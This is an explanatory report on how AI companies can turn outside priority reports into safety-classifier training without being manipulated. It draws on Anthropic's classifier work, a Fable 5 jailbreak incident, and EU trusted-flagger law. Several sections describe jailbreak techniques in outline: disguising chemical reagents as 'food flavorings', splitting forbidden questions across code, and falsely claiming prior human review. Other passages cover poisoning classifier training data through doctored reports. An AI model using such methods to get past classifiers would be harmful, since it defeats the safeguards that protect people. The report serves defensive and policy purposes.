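# How AI companies can use priority reports to improve safety classifiers without being manipulated

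## How outside reports reach a safety classifier

A safety classifier is a model that reads requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, and decides whether to block or flag them. AI companies run classifiers alongside chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude because nobody has managed to train a chatbot that refuses every harmful request. People keep finding jailbreaks, ways of wording or structuring a request that get a model to answer what it should refuse. When the chatbot fails to refuse, a classifier can still block the answer.

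Safety classifiers sometimes fail, and companies often learn of the failures from outsiders, such as a child-protection hotline, a government laboratory that tests AI models, or a security researcher seeking payment. A priority reporter is anyone whose reports a company handles through a faster or separate channel. The company can turn these reports into training examples for the next version of the classifier, which gives the reporter some influence over what the company blocks for everyone.

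AI companies publish little about how they handle these reports internally. The fullest accounts are Anthropic's descriptions of its own systems, and most of the details of the process below come from them.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier scores each piece of text, and the score is roughly an estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful. The company picks a threshold. When a score passes it, the system stops the answer or, in some of Anthropic's newer products, sends the request to a less capable model.

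The classifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request or answer that it treats as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Suppose a service receives a million requests in a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. These counts are invented, but real classifiers show the same pattern.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | False negatives | False positives | Harmless share of all blocks |
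|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 980 | 20 | 10,000 | 91% |
| Middle | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 53% |
| High | 700 | 300 | 100 | 13% |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better training, so that the classifier separates the two kinds of text more accurately. Because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones, even a 1% false-positive rate (the top row) means that most blocked requests are harmless.

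*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that guarded Claude against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version that covered only chemical weapons added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. With the prototype's broader rules, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. To set the thresholds for the chemical-weapons version, the team tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

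Averages like these hide which users the errors affect. The same classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam set and 26% of those in a much harder set. A working chemist would notice the higher rate, but it would barely change the average across all traffic.

Some false positives are also deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" around the classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model the company launched in June 2026. The classifiers block some requests that Anthropic knows are probably benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A user who reports one of these blocks is therefore objecting to Anthropic's policy.

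### Training from written rules

Sharma and colleagues begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should block and allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing mustard recipes but blocking mustard gas recipes.

A language model without the usual training to refuse then writes requests covering every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team filters out accidental refusals and creates more examples by translating the rest, paraphrasing them and putting them in the styles of known jailbreaks. It also adds a pool of harmless material. Including the examples generated from the harmless half of the constitution improved robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40%, probably because the classifier learned more precisely where the boundary between harmful and harmless lay.

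The first system used one classifier to read the request and another to score the answer as the chatbot produced each token (a word or piece of a word). The second classifier could cut the answer off midway. On a sample of attempted jailbreaks, 14% succeeded when the chatbot's own training was the only defense, 2% once the team added the request classifier, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

Training the answer classifier meant minimising this quantity for each example:

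L = λ · L_text + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ)

Here y is the label for the whole text (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and pₖ is the probability of harm that the classifier gives after reading the first k tokens. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as pₖ moves away from y. L_text measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets the weight of that term. Training therefore pushes the prediction at every token toward the text's single label, even if that label is wrong.

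Under this method, an outside report does not have to enter the training data. It may show that a rule is missing or too broad, and staff then change the rules and generate new examples. Anthropic did something close to this in August 2026, having launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the constitution to exempt benign uses, took comments from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous content. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

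### Training from a few jailbreaks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) give a language model one jailbreak that has already been seen to work. They ask the model to summarise the strategy, then write a new jailbreak in the same style for a different harmful goal. Repeating this yields about 1,000 variants per strategy. They then fine-tune a request classifier on the variants and harmless requests, and reset the threshold so that the classifier refuses about as often as before.

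They tried this on six known jailbreak strategies and three chatbots. With one observed example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6% on average. For attacks altered to imitate attackers adapting, it fell by 93.6%. Much of the improvement came from expanding the observed jailbreaks into variants. When the team only repeated the observed jailbreaks, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it used the full set of variants.

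This caused only a minimal rise in refusals for harmless users in the experiment. But the harmless requests used for training and those used to measure refusals both came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues accept that this probably made the result look better. They also assume that someone can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens, and they warn that attackers who know the procedure might design attacks around it.

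One submission becomes a thousand training examples, which presumably multiplies any mistake in it. The benchmark contains only genuine jailbreaks, so it doesn't test the effect of a false or badly labelled submission.

### What later versions changed

Separate classifiers for requests and answers could miss attacks that were recognizable only when the two were read together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told the chatbot to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent on its own. Others scattered fragments of a forbidden question through computer code and had the chatbot reassemble it.

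Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request that prompted it. This cost about 50% more computing than the older pair, so the team put a cheap filter in front and sent only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. In the final design the filter is a probe, a very small classifier that works on the numbers the chatbot computes internally while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic onward, and for those exchanges the system combines two raw scores:

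final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The resulting system uses 3.5% of the older system's computing, and paid attackers found serious flaws in it roughly a quarter as often per attempt. The redesign reduced refusals less than it improved efficiency and robustness. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, an 87% drop from the original system's 2025 figure of 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their rebuilt version of the older design on production traffic, it refused only 0.073%, and two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

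A screenshot of an alarming answer is now less useful than the whole conversation, because the classifier learns from the prompt and answer together. A probe depends on one chatbot's internal workings, so the company has to train another for each new model. Any outside reports in the training data could therefore influence classifiers for models that did not exist when the reporter wrote.

### One report, from intake to release

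Fable 5 also provides an unusually well-documented case of a single report changing a classifier. The model shares its underlying system with Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic relied on classifiers to keep that ability out of general use. Within days of the launch on 9 June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around them. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

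At intake, the reporter chooses what to send, to whom and when. The Amazon finding reached the US government, which on 12 June imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), quotes Anthropic's complaint that it had only "verbal evidence". Few reports lead to government action, and many are better documented. Anthropic's earlier bug bounty for the prototype classifiers paid outsiders for reporting flaws that met published conditions. Participants had to supply message identifiers, as Sharma and colleagues explain, so that staff could retrieve the exact exchanges. Reviewers set aside 28 of 113 reports as inapplicable, off the subject or superseded.

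Next the company tries to reproduce the failure and judge how much it matters. Anthropic ran the Amazon tasks on other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, so Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos. The administration disagreed. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said a trusted partner had broken the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's cyber abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive had declined to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's comparison is a sensible test, but the company chose it while its own product was offline. CNAS proposes that government agencies reproduce serious jailbreaks themselves and try them on models across the industry. Reporters can influence the judgment through the demonstration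 they pick, because a technique shown on an easy target will look minor even if it would have worked on a harder one.

Somebody then has to label the reported behaviour. In a July 2026 post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Finding vulnerabilities is low-risk dual use if other models can already find them, and high-risk if they can't. A reporter's description can push a borderline case either way. The same post proposes a draft severity scale for jailbreaks, running from 0 to 4, and one of its four components is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A method that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on that component, and a published one scores the maximum. Under this draft, a reporter could raise the severity of a finding by publicising it. Staff may raise the final rating above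 the calculated score but may not lower it below that score.

The label and the severity help determine which fix a company chooses. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) distinguishes adjustments to a classifier, which often take 1 to 10 days, from new defences or architecture, which take weeks to months. The choice depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how well it works, what each fix would cost and how much it would disrupt legitimate users. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers prompted both kinds of fix. They found that falsely claiming a human had already reviewed a request could get it past the classifiers, and Anthropic patched that. They also found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful questions, which led the company to restructure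 the whole safeguard. Those testers had access to classifier scores, unprotected models and internal documentation. A reporter without such access is much less likely to find a flaw that requires a redesign.

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the Amazon technique. Its announcement does not describe the training data, but if the method resembled Rapid Response, Anthropic generated the data from the reporters' examples. In testing, the new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Because the report defined both what the classifier should block and what it was tested on, better evidence would come from a held-out test set, which contains examples kept out of training and used only for measurement. Sharma and colleagues also recommend including real traffic in testing and checking that an update has not made the classifier more vulnerable to other kinds of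 jailbreak. In the Amazon case, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Department of Commerce, examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged them extraordinarily strong.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one had. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. The affected programmers had filed no report and taken no part in the decision. Biology users waited from 9 June until 7 August for relief from false positives. The two repairs differ in difficulty, so the dates alone prove little, but only the first was made in response to a government order.

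### Manipulation and reporting bias

Manipulation and reporting bias can both cause problems along this path, and they need different remedies. In manipulation, a reporter deceives the company, for instance with a doctored transcript or a false account of a conversation's purpose. One form is data poisoning, which means putting misleading examples into training data to change what a model learns. Reporting bias is the gap between the harms that get reported and the harms that occur. It does not require deceit, and it arises because some people lack the means or access to report.

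The difference is easier to see in an invented example. A company called Tarnbrook runs a general-purpose chatbot and retrains its classifier every month. All the figures here are made up.

| Source | Reports a month | Typical report |
|---|---|---|
| Child-protection hotline | 40 | Sexual content about children that the classifier missed |
| Government tester | 6 | A jailbreak with full transcripts and variants |
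| Rights-holder group | 900 | Answers reproducing lyrics or book passages |
| Bounty hunters | 120 | Jailbreaks submitted for payment |
| Ordinary users | 30,000 | A click on a "report" button, usually without explanation |

The first four have priority channels. Suppose the rights-holder group sends a transcript in which the chatbot recites a chapter of a novel, but cuts out the part where the user pasted in the chapter and asked for a spelling check. Tarnbrook can catch this manipulation by pulling the original conversation from its logs.

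Suppose that all 900 of the group's reports are accurate. They still make up 84% of the 1,066 priority reports. If Tarnbrook trains on whatever arrives, its classifier will learn far more about song lyrics than about child abuse, because the rights holders can afford staff to search for violations all day and the hotline cannot. Abuse in a language that nobody at the hotline reads produces no reports. Tarnbrook also will not learn that the classifier now blocks a teacher's harmless question about a poem unless the teacher clicks the button and someone reads the report. Checking the 900 reports would not fill these gaps, since they would all pass. Tarnbrook would have to search for cases that nobody had reported, and that search would not expose the doctored transcript.

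Selective honesty falls between manipulation and reporting bias. The rights-holder group might send only true reports but withhold every case in which the classifier blocked lawful quotation. The motive looks like manipulation, but a reviewer would find no false statement to reject. For Tarnbrook's purposes, it belongs with reporting bias, because the only way to detect it is to compare the group's reports with evidence from other sources.

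## Choosing who gets a priority channel

Tarnbrook, the invented chatbot company, has to choose its priority reporters before it can check any of their reports. It must decide what expertise to require, how independent reporters must be, which subjects they may cover, how long the arrangement lasts and what ends it. Online platforms such as YouTube have made these choices for years, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now regulates organisations with trusted flagger status.

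AI companies should apply lessons from platforms with care. A platform uses a trusted flagger's notice to decide what to do about one post, but an AI company may use a report to retrain a classifier, in which case a badly chosen reporter affects people who have never seen the disputed content.

### Trusted flaggers under EU law

Under Article 22 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), organisations, but not individuals, can apply for trusted flagger status to the Digital Services Coordinator, the Act's regulator in their home country. An applicant must show particular expertise in detecting, identifying and notifying illegal content, be independent of every online platform provider, and prepare its notices diligently, accurately and objectively. Once one regulator grants the status, platforms across the EU must give priority to the flagger's notices within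 its designated area of expertise and decide on them without undue delay. Platforms may still reject a notice.

Trusted flaggers must publish a report at least once a year, counting their notices by provider, by type of content and by the action the provider took. They must also explain how they stay independent. If a platform has information that a flagger has sent a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it must pass that information to the regulator. If the regulator sees legitimate reasons to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status during the investigation. It must revoke the status if it finds that the flagger no longer meets the conditions, but it must first give the flagger a chance to respond.

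Regulators had designated 90 trusted flaggers in 22 EU member states by 6 November 2026, according to Jahangir's *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (2026). They include child-protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms. A handful are public bodies, such as the financial supervisors that flag scams in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* listed about 70 organisations in spring 2026. About a third of them could flag intellectual property infringements, and about a third could flag violations of rules protecting minors. Trusted flaggers send about 0.1% of all the notices that very large platforms receive, according to a Commission figure cited by Euroconsumers (2026), a group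 of consumer organisations.

Platforms ran their own schemes before the law, and many still do. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a Commission study of May 2026 counted 47 voluntary schemes, of which platforms administered 31, civil society groups 12 and governmental organisations four. The organisers often chose members by reputation. This is quick, and it lets a platform admit groups from outside the EU, which cannot apply for the legal status. But it also favours organisations that the platform's staff already know, and it lets a platform leave out its critics without explaining why. Article 22 takes the choice away from platforms and gives it to a regulator. An AI company that sets up its own channel will be as free to choose members as the organisers of a voluntary scheme, so it has to set its own limits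 on how it chooses them.

The Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) on 29 May to help regulators and platforms apply Article 22 consistently. The guidelines are not binding, but BVDW (2026), a German trade association for digital businesses, expects regulators and auditors to treat them as a compliance benchmark. The Commission planned to adopt a final version in the second half of 2026, but there is no sign of one as of early December. Jahangir still described the guidelines as a draft on 18 November. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), where the national regulators meet, published a summary of its meeting the next day that covers scams and election guidelines but not trusted flaggers.

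### How much expertise to require

A mistaken report can do more damage in classifier training than in moderation, because a method like Rapid Response may copy the mistake into many training examples. This is the main reason to ask for strong proof of expertise. For example, the Irish regulator's application terms require applicants to provide documentary evidence and sign a declaration certifying their submission, and the regulator can ask for more (Coimisiún na Meán, 2024).

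This kind of paperwork is easiest for organisations with paid staff to do it. A volunteer group that monitors abuse in a minority language may know more about its subject than anyone else and still fail to complete the application. The Commission's draft therefore advises regulators to keep applications simple and request only the evidence they need. Euroconsumers also wants regulators to accept proof that an applicant has already given to another authority.

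Delays in approval can also exclude people. According to eco's *Position Paper on the Commission Draft Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026), some regulators have approved several organisations within months of their applications, while others have large backlogs and no published timetable. eco is a German internet industry association that has run a hotline for illegal content for 30 years, so it has experience both with reporting content and with representing companies that receive reports. The Commission's draft guidelines would let regulators take applications out of order when an applicant covers a neglected area. AI companies could do the same with almost no extra work, and it would help correct reporting bias when they choose who gets a channel.

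Tarnbrook should also require applicants to understand the harm they report on, but it can be relaxed about their technical skill. A child-protection hotline can recognise a coded request for abuse material but may not know how to write up a jailbreak. Tarnbrook's engineers can reproduce the jailbreak themselves, but they need the hotline's knowledge of the code words. The company could test applicants' knowledge of the harm by asking them to label a few dozen past cases, including harmless ones that look alarming. A small group can pass such a test without a compliance department.

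### Independence from the company and from paying clients

Article 22 requires independence from platforms, but under the Commission's draft, taking a platform's money would not by itself disqualify an organization. Euroconsumers and eco both support this reading. eco points out that hotlines in the INHOPE network, which hand
les reports of child sexual abuse material, have cooperated with platforms for up to 30 years, and that an automatic exclusion would rule out some of the most experienced reporters. This point is sound, although eco has an interest because it operates a hotline and represents internet companies.

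Funding is more likely to make an organization withhold reports than invent them. A hotline that depends on Tarnbrook for half its budget has little reason to make up classifier failures, but it may hesitate to report an embarrassing one, or to publish it if Tarnbrook does nothing. Tarnbrook can't detect this by checking the reports it receives. If organizations have to disclose their funding, Tarnbrook and the public at least know when a lack of reports may not mean a lack of problems.

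Commercial interests, by contrast, encourage excessive reporting. *Private companies can become 'trusted flaggers,' EU digital law draft guidance says* (Brandstätter, 2026) describes a draft that would admit private companies and rights holders but subject them to closer scrutiny by regulators. BVDW objects that the guidelines should not distinguish between commercial and other applicants, because Article 22 does not. eco adds that security firms reporting phishing sites for paying clients have good reason to be accurate, because false alarms damage their client relationships and their credibility with platforms.

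eco's example is well chosen, perhaps too well. A bank gains nothing when its contractor takes down an innocent website. A publisher may gain when a chatbot refuses to quote a novel at all, even where quotation is lawful, and the cost falls on students and reviewers who are nobody's client. So the question for Tarnbrook is whether the applicant or its clients would benefit from false positives. Where they would, closer scrutiny is fair, whatever the applicant's legal form. eco itself accepts that regulators may check whether an applicant's notices have a disproportionate effect on legal content, and suggests that applicants who represent private interests disclose whose interests they are.

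### Independence from governments

The Act requires trusted flaggers to be independent of platforms, but not of governments. Recital 61, part of its explanatory preamble, names police internet referral units and Europol, the EU's police agency, as possible trusted flaggers for terrorist content. *Brussels is finishing its censorship machine* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in Brussels Signal, complains that a ministry can gain a priority lane this way without the safeguards of a formal removal order. Its description of the Act's text is accurate.

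Formal orders against illegal content come under Article 9 of the Act. In paragraph 31 of the draft, the Commission advises regulators that national authorities able to issue these orders should not also be trusted flaggers. Authorities without that power remain eligible, as does a department of an authority that has it, provided the department cannot issue orders itself and has "sufficient management and operational autonomy". Jahangir recounts the draft's two examples. In the good practice example, a regulator rejects a market surveillance authority because platforms could not tell in which capacity it was writing. In the poor practice example, a platform treats notices from an autonomous department as removal orders, although the department cannot issue them.

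Critics welcomed the paragraph but thought it too weak. The *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026), from two organisations that campaign for free expression, asks regulators to refuse the status to law enforcement as a general rule. Police can already use legal orders, and platforms might treat a police notice as an order without the protections attached to one. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), which brings technology companies together with rights groups, adds that a police unit with no power to order removals may still be investigating or prosecuting someone over the post it flags. GNI also complains that the draft never explains what counts as sufficient autonomy. Even eco, which wants looser rules for companies, doubts that anyone could distinguish a non-binding notice from a binding order in practice.

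The Commission partly answers this in the draft, where it tells regulators to verify that applicants are free from political influence and reminds platforms to assess every notice independently. It can also point to recital 61, which gives police units as an example of trusted flaggers, so a general refusal of police applicants would be hard to reconcile with it.

### The Frontex proposal

On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of Frontex, the EU's border agency. The reform would be in tension with paragraph 31, which has not yet been adopted. Frontex would gain an Online Monitoring and Response Centre, which would watch public social media posts, notify platforms of illegal material and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove material or hand over information about individual users.

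The Commission argues that smuggling networks organise border crossings through social media and adapt quickly, so somebody has to watch for their posts and report them. The Brussels Times' *EU border control* (2026) reports that Commissioner Magnus Brunner, presenting the wider reform, said Frontex should spot risks before an event becomes a crisis. The Commission also maintains that the proposal respects the legal difference between a notice and an order, because platforms would still decide what to do with a notice.

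EFF and 27 other organisations asked the Commission to withdraw these powers (Gullo, *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status*, 2026). They predict that platforms will inevitably treat Frontex notices as "proxy takedown orders". They also doubt that national authorities would act independently enough when an EU agency asks them for an order, or that users would learn what had happened and be able to challenge it. The centre's remit also includes disinformation, much of which is legal, but a trusted flagger may only report content it considers illegal.

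Asha Allen of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe told Jahangir that the proposal contradicts the Commission's draft guidelines. It may not contradict their literal wording, because paragraph 31 is about national authorities that can issue orders, and Frontex is an EU agency that could only request them. But the draft's reasoning is that platforms should not have to guess in what capacity an authority is writing, and this applies fully to Frontex. A platform that rejected a Frontex notice would know that Frontex could go straight to a national authority for an order. The opponents have the stronger argument, though "inevitably" overstates it. No law enforcement body held the status as of November 2026, so there is no record of how platforms would react.

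A ban on government reporters would hurt AI companies more than it hurts platforms. Anthropic would have lost the government testers whose universal jailbreak led it to restructure a safeguard. But CAISI's parent department also administers most US export controls, the legal tool that took Fable 5 offline. Nothing in the public account suggests that CAISI used this connection as leverage, but staff at an AI company might still find it hard to treat a CAISI report as only a suggestion.

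One option is to give government testers a priority channel for technical findings only. Engineers can test a reported jailbreak themselves. They have no comparable test for a ministry's view that some political content is dangerous, so their response is much more likely to depend on who sent the report.

### How wide a mandate to give

Article 22 gives priority only to notices within the flagger's designated area, and regulators have defined those areas very differently. The animal welfare group IFAW France may flag only animal welfare violations. The French child-protection service e-Enfance has eight areas, including scams, illegal products and risks to public security. A French association for the prevention of alcohol addiction has a single area, which appears on the Commission's list as "risk for public security". That label is too vague to show which of the association's notices deserve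 priority.

Narrow mandates make sense because expertise in one kind of harm rarely carries over to another. Tarnbrook's rights-holder group may be excellent at recognising song lyrics but very poor at judging whether a chemistry answer is dangerous. A narrow mandate also limits the damage if a reporter turns dishonest or someone takes over their account. But harms overlap. People who blackmail children with sexual images are also committing fraud, so a hotline confined to "sexual content" might have to send part of such a case through the ordinary queue. A mandate that covers the cases the hotline actually handles, such as the sexual exploitation of children and the extortion connected with it, avoids most of this problem.

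Geography also matters to a flagger's mandate. The draft suggests that by carefully assessing one trusted flagger's notice, a platform may recognise that the content is also illegal in other member states. EFF and ARTICLE 19 object that legality may depend on completely different national laws. The Commission can reply that a precise notice sometimes makes the illegality obvious without detailed legal analysis, and the two organisations concede this for a single country. Their objection is stronger for a safety classifier, which usually applies the same rule wherever the user is. If Tarnbrook trained its classifier on reports of speech that is illegal in Germany, the classifier would probably block the same speech in countries where it is lawful. Tarnbrook should therefore judge reports against its own published policy and handle national prohibitions with separate rules for each country.

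### How long the status lasts and what ends it

Trusted flaggers keep their status indefinitely unless a regulator intervenes. GNI argues that a change of government, funding or training could undermine an organisation's independence without anyone noticing, and that organisations that become inactive or change purpose could keep their privileged access. It wants government-affiliated flaggers to reapply every two years and meet performance standards, such as a minimum share of precise and well-supported notices.

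Renewal would require a hotline with three employees to repeat its application and a regulator with a backlog to process it. An AI company can reduce this work by asking only what has changed since the last application. It also has more reason than a platform to want an expiry date, because chatbots and the attacks on them change quickly. A group that was expert in one generation of jailbreaks may know little about the next.

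Suspending a reporter involves the same tension between speed and fairness. Article 22 calls for immediate suspension once the regulator opens an investigation, before it has found anything wrong. This keeps bad notices from getting priority during the investigation, but it also lets hostile groups get an honest flagger suspended by generating complaints. EFF and ARTICLE 19 don't discuss suspension, but they warn of abusive campaigns against civil society groups that act as flaggers and ask for mechanisms to protect them. Euroconsumers wants regulators to treat a first concern differently from repeated failures, and to give the flagger the findings, the reasons and a reasonable time to answer.

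Platforms also object to paragraph 100 of the draft, which would require them to make a detailed assessment before reporting a bad flagger to the regulator. eco proposes letting platforms submit substantial evidence and leaving the detailed assessment to the regulator. If reporting a bad flagger takes a lot of work, many platforms will instead give that flagger's notices less attention, and the regulator will never find out.

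Suspension can be gentler for Tarnbrook than in EU law, because the company can immediately stop using a suspended hotline's reports as training data but keep reading them. If one of them describes a child in danger, staff will still see it. Revocation is harder to get right, since Tarnbrook would be both accuser and judge, and might be tempted to remove a reporter whose findings were accurate but embarrassing. Someone outside the company should hear appeals.

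### Whether trusted status weakens other checks

EFF and ARTICLE 19 also worry that platforms examine priority notices less thoroughly when deciding whether content is illegal. They say there is evidence of this, and they ask the Commission to acknowledge the risk. Paragraph 83 of the draft partly addresses this concern by stating that priority does not relieve a platform of its duty to make informed and diligent decisions. BVDW, which represents companies that would have to do this, agrees. But reminding reviewers to be careful will not help much if they have learned to trust a sender. The draft apparently also recommends an additional verification step for trusted flaggers' notices, which eco opposes as a significant burden with no basis in the Act.

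AI companies can avoid some of this difficulty because they decide what priority means. For example, Tarnbrook can promise that a person will read a hotline's report within hours, without promising how soon the report will affect the classifier.

A related concern is that platforms may no longer have time for groups without official flagger status, including those outside Europe with experience of other regions. The Commission replies that voluntary partnerships may continue, and paragraph 126 of the draft lets platforms open the trusted flaggers' channels to other partners as long as trusted flaggers keep their priority. However, the law does not require platforms to keep listening to these groups. EFF and ARTICLE 19 also caution against relying too much on flaggers to identify systemic risks, since flaggers see individual posts, while some risks come from the design of the service. Similarly,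 Tarnbrook's hotline can report answers that the classifier missed, but it cannot see how often the classifier blocks harmless questions from teenagers about their own bodies.

### How far the law reaches AI companies

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties this brings, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. These additional duties do not include giving priority to reports from trusted flaggers.

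Article 22 is in the Act's section on providers of online platforms. Article 3 defines an online platform as a hosting service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public, meaning to a potentially unlimited number of people. The Act defines a search engine separately, as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites, so the designation doesn't make ChatGPT an online platform. An ordinary conversation doesn't fit the platform definition either, because the chatbot gives its answer to one user, not to the public.

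Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and that it is unsettled how the chat function will be treated. They see a case for counting the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even if the Commission agreed, OpenAI would have to assess those risks but would not automatically have to prioritize anyone's reports. Article 35 mentions cooperation with trusted flaggers as one possible way for a very large service to reduce its risks. OpenAI could choose it, and the Commission might ask why it had not, but the article allows other measures.

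Article 22 could apply to some AI companies' products. If users can publish generated videos to a public feed, the feed seems to be an online platform, unless it is only a minor and ancillary feature of another service or the provider is a small enterprise. Trusted flaggers' notices about the published videos would then get priority. But a notice under the Act identifies specific items of allegedly illegal content on the service, so the Act gives no priority to a report that a certain style of prompt gets past the classifier.

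An AI company is therefore largely free to decide who gets a priority channel to its classifier team. No regulator vets applicants or protects them from unfair removal, so the company has to do both through its own terms.

### Admission terms for Tarnbrook

Article 22 does not prevent several organisations with the same owner from each obtaining the status, so Tarnbrook's terms have to address this. A record label could also report through three anti-piracy agencies, making it appear that three independent sources agree that the classifier is missing something. Tarnbrook needs to know who owns each reporter and whom it reports for before it gives any weight to agreement between them.

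The terms below apply to the hotline, the government tester and the rights-holder group. Individual bounty hunters follow the bounty's rules instead. The time limits are starting points, and no research supports the exact numbers.

1. Any organisation may apply, from any country, if it knows a harm that the classifier should catch. It can prove this with documents or by labelling a set of past cases, some of them harmless. Tarnbrook considers applicants from neglected subjects and languages first.
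2. The applicant names its owners, parent and sister organisations, main funders, and every client for whom it will report. It discloses money from Tarnbrook or Tarnbrook's competitors, any lawsuit or investigation involving Tarnbrook, and any way in which it or its clients would profit from extra blocking. It reports changes within 30 days.
3. Tarnbrook counts organisations under common control as one reporter. Control means holding most of the votes, appointing most of the board, or deciding in practice what the other organisation reports. Reports for the same client also count together, whichever agency sends them.
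4. A public authority that can issue orders to Tarnbrook may not hold the status. A separate unit without that power may hold it for technical findings only. Legal orders go to a different address, and staff never treat a report as an order.
5. Each reporter receives a written mandate that describes the harms and languages it covers. Other reports go to the ordinary queue, except that staff read any report of immediate danger to a person at once.
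6. Priority means a faster reading. Tarnbrook judges each report against its published policy and decides separately whether to train on it.
7. The reporter supplies original evidence where the law allows, and explains how it chose its cases: everything it found, a sample, or what a client requested.
8. Each year Tarnbrook publishes the number of reports it accepted and rejected from each reporter and marks those linked to governments. It withholds the names of individual staff, and of any organisation that publicity would endanger.
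9. The status lasts two years. To renew it, the reporter declares what has changed and labels a fresh set of cases.
10. Tarnbrook may suspend a reporter at once on credible evidence of deception, hidden control or a hijacked account. It gives reasons within five working days and aims to decide within 30 days. Meanwhile staff read the reporter's messages but keep them out of training.
11. Honest mistakes lead first to a warning and a chance to improve. Tarnbrook revokes the status for fabrication, deliberate concealment or repeated failure, after the reporter has seen the findings and had 14 days to answer. An outside reviewer hears appeals.
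12. Tarnbrook may not suspend or remove a reporter for criticising it in public.

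## What priority should mean and how accurate priority reporters are

Tarnbrook has now admitted its hotline, its government tester and its rights-holder group as priority reporters, and it has to decide which privileges to give them. Companies often grant three together. Faster review means staff read a priority reporter's messages before other people's. A lower standard of proof means staff act on evidence they would reject from a stranger. Direct use in training means reports go into the classifier's training data without anyone deciding whether they belong there.

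Article 22 of the DSA grants only faster review, but the other two privileges can develop through habit. A reviewer who has found the hotline right forty times in a row may skim its next report, and an engineer who needs labelled examples quickly may use the hotline's reports as training labels because they are already sorted by type of harm.

### How far a good record goes

Faster review for accurate reporters is easy to defend. If nine in ten of the hotline's reports describe a real failure of the classifier, and only one in fifty clicks on the "report" button does, a reviewer who starts with the hotline will find many more failures per hour. A mistaken report wastes some of the reviewer's time but does little other harm. Speed should also depend on what the report is about. A report of a child in danger from a new hotline with no record should be reviewed before a report from a rights-holder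 group with a perfect record, which can wait until the next day.

A lower standard of proof is harder to defend, and it depends on what Tarnbrook does with the report. Suppose it can block something at once and check afterwards. Let p be the chance that the report is right, H the harm that an immediate block prevents if it is right, and C the cost to harmless users if it is wrong. Blocking first makes sense when

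p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

If H is 50 times C, the reporter only has to be right about 2% of the time. If H is a quarter of C, the reporter has to be right more than 80% of the time. So almost any competent reporter is accurate enough for the gravest harms, and the reporter's record is decisive only for harms of moderate severity. This assumes a narrow, temporary block, such as blocking one coded phrase for 48 hours. A broad or permanent block raises C, and therefore the accuracy required.

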